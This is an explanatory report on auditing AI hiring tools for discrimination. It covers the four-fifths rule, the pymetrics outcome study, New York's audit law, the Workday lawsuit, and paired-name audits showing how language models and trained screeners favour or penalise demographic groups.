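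## Audits that use the outcomes of real applicants

US regulators look for discrimination by comparing how often each group of applicants passes, and in 2026 researchers applied this method to about four million real applications. They found large racial gaps in some jobs, which earlier audits of the same software had missed. This is strong evidence that a hiring model can disadvantage a group, but much weaker evidence that the model learned to do so from recruiters.

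### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the "four-fifths rule", the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the group's selection rate is substantially below the highest.

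Suppose a model recommends 240 of 400 white applicants for an accounting post, and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.67. To see whether luck could explain the gap, an auditor calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate, 280/500 = 0.56. This gives z = 0.20/0.0555, or 3.6. If the model treated the groups alike, chance would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time, so auditors count anything above 1.96 as statistically significant. The post therefore shows adverse impact.

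With a tenth as many applicants, the model might recommend 24 of 40 in one group and 4 of 10 in the other. The ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 1.1, and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 40,000 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 58% would give a z of almost 6 but a ratio of 0.97. Requiring both tests excludes gaps that may be due to chance and gaps that are real but small.

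The four-fifths rule is lenient when most people pass. If a model passes 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule even though the model rejects the second group four times as often. The method also doesn't account for qualifications. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

### How pooling jobs hides a disparity

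A vendor may supply models for hundreds of jobs, and the result of an audit can depend on whether the auditor adds them together. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

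| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures show perfect equality even though each job shows adverse impact. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance still faces the adverse impact in finance hiring.

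Pooling can also hide a disparity that disfavors the same group in every job. Suppose a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs where its impact ratio is 0.70 and the rest go to jobs where it is 0.97. If the most-selected group passes at the same rate in every job, the pooled ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold.

### Four million applications to play games

pymetrics, the vendor that tests applicants with computer games, gave a Stanford-led team its records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, the company could remove confidential information from the resulting paper but could not veto its findings. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe how the screening worked. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure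 traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. A model for the position turned their play into a score between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.5 got a recommendation. On average, 58% did. Employers made the final decisions, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so they were unlikely to consider people whom the model had not recommended.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, Black applicants' impact ratio was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier used the same method and found no disparity of legal concern. The results changed when the team tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

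| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

(Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group.)

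Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance. The counts in the table therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence for each position and keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to at most 5%. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 82 positions because the same procedure flagged only four positions for adverse impact on white applicants.

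If Black applicants to the flagged positions had passed at the same rate as the group with the highest pass rate, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the warehouse and finance example, in which gaps cancel out, was "roughly the pattern we found". The paper's counts suggest a slightly different explanation. Very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the pooled figures probably looked acceptable mainly because many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in others. Smaller gaps in Black applicants' favor may also have contributed.

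Differences between men and women were much smaller. Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women and one on men. When the team divided applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These figures are higher than the one for Black applicants as a whole, partly because, with more groups to compare, the most-selected group is more likely to have a high rate by chance, especially if it is small.

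About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total number of people affected. This is reasonable, although people who state their race may perform differently from people who don't. The study also applies a US standard to worldwide hiring. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some of the flagged positions may therefore be outside US law. The results also may not apply to models that read résumés.

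### Models built from current employees

pymetrics trained a model for each client to tell two sets of people apart. One set consisted of at least 50 current employees in the role, and the other of random profiles from pymetrics' database. The employer chose the employees, whom BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of the platform, describes as "top performers".

So recruiters influenced these models only indirectly, through the people they had hired, and not through their decisions to pass or reject applicants. The models also learned to distinguish employees from outsiders, not strong employees from weak ones, so they could learn any trait that set the employees apart, whether or not it helped them do the work.

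One of the games uses balloons to measure willingness to take risks. Suppose 35 of an employer's 50 chosen employees play it boldly (70%), compared with half the people in the database. A model that used only this fact, and gave the two groups equal weight, would score a bold player at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.58 and a cautious one at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.38. It would recommend every bold player and no cautious ones. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants played boldly, the impact ratio would be 0.67, as in the accounting example. The model would receive no information about race, and cautious employees might be just as good at the job.

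The pymetrics design builds in something like status quo bias, whatever the recruiters thought. A comparison with the general public, which may explain Amazon's tool, would do the same. That explanation is a guess, but pymetrics documented its method. If recruiters did hire a familiar type of person for bad reasons, the model would continue their preference to the extent that this type played the games differently from other people.

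Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence, so it does not establish whether the design caused the racial gaps. Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the employees whom the models learned from "likely aren't very diverse". The researchers had no data on who the employees were, so they could not check whether the gaps were larger where most of those employees were white.

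pymetrics also tried to remove adverse impact from each model before clients used it. Researchers whom the company funded inspected seven models and found that it had constrained them in this way during training. The constraint may have failed later because real applicants for a job played differently from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model, but the study can't confirm this.

### Rejection across employers

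Because one vendor screened for many employers, the researchers could also follow people across applications. Among people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The comparison for four positions is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

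Applicants had fewer separate chances than they may have realized. pymetrics stored their game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so playing badly once could affect applications to several employers. Also, 42 of its models were used for positions at more than one employer, and an applicant would get the same score from the same model each time.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on a single vendor causes extra rejections. For comparison, they used an earlier study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The share of invented applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who decide independently would tend to reject the same weak ones. The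 comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the extra rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

To better measure how much the models agreed, the researchers ran a simulation in which pymetrics applied 495 models to each of about 1,000 random applicants. Of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful got recommendations from 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

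This agreement also makes a bias harder to escape. An applicant rejected because of one recruiter's bias may still get a job elsewhere, but if many employers' models have the same bias, few of them will hire such applicants and learn how they perform.

### New York City's audit law and the vendor's reply

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for differences by race and sex. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an independent auditor must do this every year, and that the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates it uses such a tool. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. None of these requirements sets a minimum impact ratio.

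pymetrics' platform passed an audit of this kind in 2023. BABL AI reviewed tests that pymetrics had carried out on its own applications from 2022, pooled across jobs and employers. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.915, and the overall verdict was "PASS". BABL AI added that it did not certify the model as free of bias. One of its tables lists 197,821 men, but the men in the breakdown by race add up to 237,416, so the sexes appear to have changed places in one of the tables.

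The pass doesn't contradict the later study, because pooled data produced a ratio of about 0.9 in both. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's official example of an audit also appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An auditor who follows that example could therefore miss the disparities the researchers found. They recommend testing each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination do.

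Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the study (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, 2026). The closest thing to a reply is a statement in Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* that candidates of both sexes and various races have "nearly equal chances of advancing". The statement relies on BABL AI's audit and doesn't address the results for individual positions.

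The city has also done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review found enforcement "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. In a newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DiNapoli's office said the department struggled to spot violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The department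 agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, a software vendor, discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. No court has decided whether this is true. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, saying he had applied to 80 to 100 positions since 2018 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a later ruling that claims under California law could also proceed. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and reject group claims on the other grounds (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block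 AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the applicants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation. The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### Which bias, if any, produced the gap

An audit of outcomes can show that a gap exists without identifying what caused it. Dan Jurafsky, another author of the pymetrics study, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that "we don't know what is causing these disparities".

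In the accounting example, 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants passed. The model in the balloon example produced these rates by looking for people who resembled current employees, but the order of applications could also produce them. For example, a recruiter might pass two-thirds of the applications they read early and one-third of those they read late, regardless of race. If 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants applied early, the pass rates would again be 60% and 40%. A recruiter who held Black applicants to a higher standard could produce the same rates, and so could a real difference in qualifications. The impact ratio would be 0.67 in all four cases, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell which cause was responsible.

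An audit by race and sex can also miss a cognitive bias completely. If a model undervalues people from small firms, and members of every group are equally likely to come from one, all the impact ratios will be 1. An employer could calculate the same ratios for any recorded feature, for example by comparing applicants from small and large firms, or those with and without a recent career gap. It would then have to find out whether any difference was justified.

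To trace a gap to its source, an investigator would need records that go beyond race and outcome:

| Possible source | Records needed | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' bias against a group | The original decisions in the training data, and who made them | Whether the model's gap changes when the developer retrains it on decisions by different recruiters |
| Recency bias or another order effect | The time and order of each decision | Whether the gap disappears among applicants whom recruiters saw at the same point |
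| Status quo bias, or a model built to find people like current staff | The backgrounds of past hires and of the employees used as examples | Whether the gap changes when the developer chooses different examples |
| Affective bias | The letters or interviews that recruiters judged, with second opinions from other people | Whether tone predicts the decisions among equally qualified applicants |
| A real difference in performance | Work results for people whom the model would have rejected | Whether people who perform equally well are equally likely to pass |

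Knowing who made each decision is most useful when the employer assigns applications to recruiters at random. Otherwise, a recruiter who rejects more people may have received weaker applications. Changing a single detail, such as a name, can show whether a model reacts to it, but pymetrics' games contain no names.

Getting the work results in the last row requires exploration. Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants past the algorithm to see how they do. The employer would have to track how they perform on the job as well as in the interview.

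## Audits that change one detail of an application

A paired-application audit submits near-identical applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the responses. Economists used this method to test employers long before anyone tried it on hiring models. It gives strong evidence about whether the detail changes decisions, but not about where the bias came from. Recent audits suggest that much of the bias in general language models didn't come from recruiters, although a model trained on real employers' decisions learned their age bias.

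### From testing employers to testing models

British researchers were sending employers invented applications by about 1970. The best-known American study is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They chose names that were distinctively Black or white in Massachusetts birth records, dropped those that people in Chicago didn't recognize as Black or white, and assigned the rest to résumés at random. Résumés with white names got about one callback per 10 sent, and those with Black names about one per 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

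Employment records can't isolate the effect of race, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors differed in ways other than race and knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the same résumé sometimes had a Black name and sometimes a white one, and only the names could explain the gap in callbacks. A name might also suggest social class, so they compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship.

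*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost. A model might therefore inherit a large racial gap or almost none, depending on which firm's decisions it was trained on. The gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran the firms' hiring websites, so screening software probably doesn't explain the differences between firms.

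Models are easier to test than employers, who might notice if they received the same résumé twice under different names. Collier's 1986 test of the St George's program was a paired audit with a single application. An auditor could run the same test on the accounting applicants in the previous section, where 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants passed. If changing the names didn't change any decisions, the names could not be causing the gap.

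An audit that changes one detail of an application measures only the effect of that detail. If changing one clue to race has no effect, the model might still be using others. Similarly, a model that marks down members of a netball club would show no bias in a test that changed only men's names to women's.

### Testing tone, career gaps and order

The same design could test for the three cognitive biases, provided the auditor keeps everything else the same.

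| Bias | Detail to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | A large last employer becomes a small one | Job title, duties and dates |
| Recency bias, career gap | A one-year gap moves from last year to ten years ago | Total experience and the order of jobs |
| Recency bias, order | The application moves from first to last in the list | All the applications in the list |
| Affective bias | "Reduced the month-end close" becomes "Thrilled to have reduced the month-end close" | The achievement and the rest of the letter |

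A test of career gaps can easily go wrong. If the auditor fills the gap with another year of work, the applicant also gains a year of experience, and any change in the model's output might be due to that experience. Even a well-designed test can show only that a detail affects the output, not whether it should.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, describe a small example in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They had language models write résumés for 100 invented candidates and then add one signal at a time, such as age, place of residence or disability. The changes in scores stayed within the researchers' limits for every signal. Two of the nine measures gave borderline warnings, but one of these warnings also appeared for the neutral résumés, so that one may have been noise. Using a language model to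 write the variants is risky, because the model may make an applicant seem more or less qualified while adding the signal.

Webster included a résumé with no name as a control. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, regardless of whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. An audit that compared only named résumés could have missed this.

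### A reversal between older and newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of invented applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

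Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, the white applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, and the result is about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

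Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black names over white names, by between 0.37 points and 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues also tested 13 of the models for bias by sex. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gap by sex, in percentage points |
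|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

Gao and colleagues put the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers at 1.6 points, and write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger. But Kline and colleagues' main figure is 2.1 points, which is almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap.

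The average gap also understates how much a name can help or hurt an individual applicant. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences canceled out between the two groups.

### Audits that disagree

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because it depends on one old model, GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found a preference for men, but another large audit of the same model found a small preference for women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs, and women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. The two teams used different résumés and instructions, and Gao's team asked for a yes or no instead of a score. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

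An and colleagues also show that averaging results for men and women can hide a racial bias. Compared with white men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, white women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher. Black women therefore scored 0.16 points higher than white women, and averaging this with the 0.30-point deficit for Black men puts Black applicants only 0.07 points below white applicants. Gao and colleagues' racial results combine men and women, so they could hide a similar penalty for Black men.

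These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but many applicants score close to any cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% would pass. Compared with white men's chances, Black men's would be 1.4 percentage points lower and Black women's 1.7 points higher. The researchers' later summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favored women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

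An older study by Wilson and Caliskan found much stronger preferences, mostly in the opposite direction. They gave the same résumés different names and compared how open-source models evaluated them for a particular job, as they explain in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. HR Dive reports that across 550 real résumés, the models favored white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favored Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often the models favored a group, not how strongly. The models ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that answers yes or no.

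Other audits fit the newer pattern better. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name in four models, including in tests of Indian surnames associated with caste.

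Current language models usually favor women or show no preference by sex. The results for race are less consistent, and some models may still disadvantage Black men.

### Whether the model picks the better applicant

A model that chose at random would show no bias in any of these tests, but it would be useless for hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of résumés in which one applicant is clearly better qualified. The researchers took 186 real job descriptions and wrote a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a stronger version by adding some of the preferred qualifications and a weaker one by removing some of the required ones.

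Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant in 96% of these pairs. Many of the other models scored 95% or lower, and they did worse when the two résumés were more alike. Larger and newer models generally did better, so today's best models may do better still. But these were easy cases, because the better applicant had everything the other had and more. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and a good result here doesn't show that a model can weigh those strengths against each other.

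Castleman and colleagues also tested equally qualified applicants, for whom the right answer was to choose neither, but models often picked one. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study did rank equal applicants as tied, but those applications differed in a single detail, while Castleman and colleagues also reworded one résumé in each pair. Rewording may keep a model from treating two résumés that describe the same skills as tied. When Castleman and colleagues required models to choose one applicant, some favored Black and female candidates for certain jobs, including software engineering.

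Roy and colleagues varied the qualifications in the résumés they tested and found that numerical scores generally reflected the changes better than pass-or-fail decisions. An audit that asks for yes-or-no answers, as Gao and colleagues' did, may therefore miss preferences too small to change the answer.

Equal decisions can also hide differences inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal numbers that tracked an applicant's expertise, and strengthening or weakening this pattern changed hiring rates. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced those rates did. An audit of decisions alone would miss this difference, though it is unclear whether it would ever affect a real applicant.

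### What later training adds

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict ordinary text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Gao and colleagues suggest that pre-training gave models a preference for white names, and that post-training first reversed this preference and later moved models closer to neutral. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. Neither idea explains much without a comparison of the same models before and after post-training.

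Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and any disability. The table compares the post-trained models' results with those of earlier experiments on human employers.

| Comparison | Positive responses from employers | Positive responses from models |
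|---|---|---|
| Black candidates compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |

Wang and colleagues could test ten models both before and after post-training. In these models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. But the pre-trained models had barely responded to anything, including qualifications, and post-training also made the weight on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the weight on sex and race grew by roughly a tenth to a half, while the weight on disability shrank.

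The pre-trained models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so post-training amplified a preference instead of reversing one. This doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' explanation well. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues stated race outright, while Gao and colleagues implied it through names. A model that has learned to avoid racism may react more strongly to an explicit label.

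Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully public, to find out why disability fared worst. In the safety examples, texts that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for sex, and 40% less common than for race. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes from one model family, and nobody changed the data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

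The racial results are hard to explain as a copy of employers' decisions, since employers penalize Black applicants and most of these models favor them. The results for sex and disability run in the same direction as employers' biases, so the models may have inherited some of those biases. They could have picked them up from stories, news or research about work as easily as from hiring decisions.

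In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) warn that scientific papers on human biases could lead models to reproduce those biases. They found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen tended to follow what other people had reportedly done, even when the reports clearly gave no information about those people's preferences. Their experiments concerned economic choices, but a model might similarly show recency bias because its training data included descriptions of it.

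### Stereotypes from chance results

A language model can also develop a bias during the task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, choosing each time among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). After each choice, they told the model whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

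The vacancies fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how far each group became concentrated in particular types:

stratification = 2 − H

The score is 2 minus the entropy, in bits, of a group's jobs across four types, so it rises as the jobs become more concentrated. A group spread equally across all four types scores 0, one split equally between two types scores 1, and one with a single type scores 2. Random choices averaged 0.25, because they rarely divide 40 vacancies evenly. People averaged 0.84, the most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

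Suppose a Tufa doctor succeeds in the first round. The model picks another Tufa for the next doctor's post, and with a 90% success rate, that doctor will probably succeed too. The model never learns that a Weki would have done just as well. It explores too little, like the company that stopped interviewing people from small firms. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had earlier argued, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, that human stereotypes can arise in this way.

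The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, which is good evidence that these stereotypes didn't come from the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning step by step, its pattern was more consistent between games, so it may have reacted to the groups' names or order.

Newer and larger models concentrated the groups more than older ones did. Telling the models to aim for diversity reduced this the most, while making their answers more random did little.

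Every applicant in the imaginary city was equally likely to succeed, so repeating a successful choice didn't make later hires less likely to succeed. The groups still ended up in very different jobs. The result applies to a system that remembers its earlier choices and learns how they turned out. A screener that scores each résumé separately, with no memory of the others, couldn't form a stereotype in this way.

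### A model trained on real callbacks

The best evidence that hiring models inherit recruiters' biases comes from models trained directly on employers' decisions. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 40,000 invented résumés to US employers hiring shop assistants, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards. Comparable résumés were given different ages. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 but 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues then trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm might to automate its recruiters' decisions.

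Their main measure compares the shares of younger and older applicants whom the model would select, among those who did not get a callback. The first model selected 3.8 percentage points more of the younger ones. Because the applicants' qualifications were comparable, the preference for youth almost certainly came from the employers. This evidence is more direct than that from Amazon, where nobody outside the company knows which label the model was trained to predict. Unlike in the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, nobody had to add the bias deliberately.

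A common remedy is to resample the training data. Sariola and colleagues randomly removed older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained a new model. When they compared the model with the employers' decisions, it now favored older applicants by 3.1 points, so resampling appeared to have overcorrected. But the employers' decisions were biased, so some of the model's apparent mistakes were good choices. The researchers therefore estimated which decisions had depended on age and reversed them. When they compared the same model with these corrected decisions, it favored younger applicants by 4.2 points.

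An invented example from the paper shows how correcting the labels can widen the measured gap between groups. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants got no callback, and a model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Counting them among the applicants who should have been rejected raises the younger group's rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks, and the model selected 15 of them, removing them lowers the older group's rate to 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model hasn't changed.

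Sariola and colleagues used what amounts to a paired audit to choose which labels to repair. They trained a model to predict each applicant's chance of a callback, first at their real age and then with the age group switched. They reversed the decisions where age seemed to matter most until the callback rates were equal. When they also trained on the repaired labels, the gap fell from 4.2 to 1.7 points.

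The repaired labels are estimates, since nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age. The 4.2-point gap therefore depends partly on which decisions the researchers reversed. A more direct check would be to change only the ages in the applications and see whether the resampled model's scores changed. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who had received a callback and one who hadn't, they ranked the first higher less than 60% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn employers' age bias, and it shows the risk of judging a remedy against biased decisions. It is weaker evidence about how much bias remains after resampling.

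Proxies made the standard check even less reliable. Employers favored Spanish speakers, so Sariola and colleagues made Spanish a proxy for age by removing applicants until 90% of the younger ones but only 10% of the older ones spoke it. After resampling, a neural network appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points when judged by the employers' decisions, but it favored younger applicants by 27 points when judged by the repaired labels.

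The approach used to study age discrimination, which is a bias against a group, could also show whether models inherit cognitive biases. Researchers would send employers résumés that varied only in tone or in the timing of a career gap, train a model on the callbacks, and then vary the same detail in new applications given to the model. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés varied in career gaps, but the ones with fewer gaps also tended to have more experience and extra skills, so their data can't isolate the effect of a gap.
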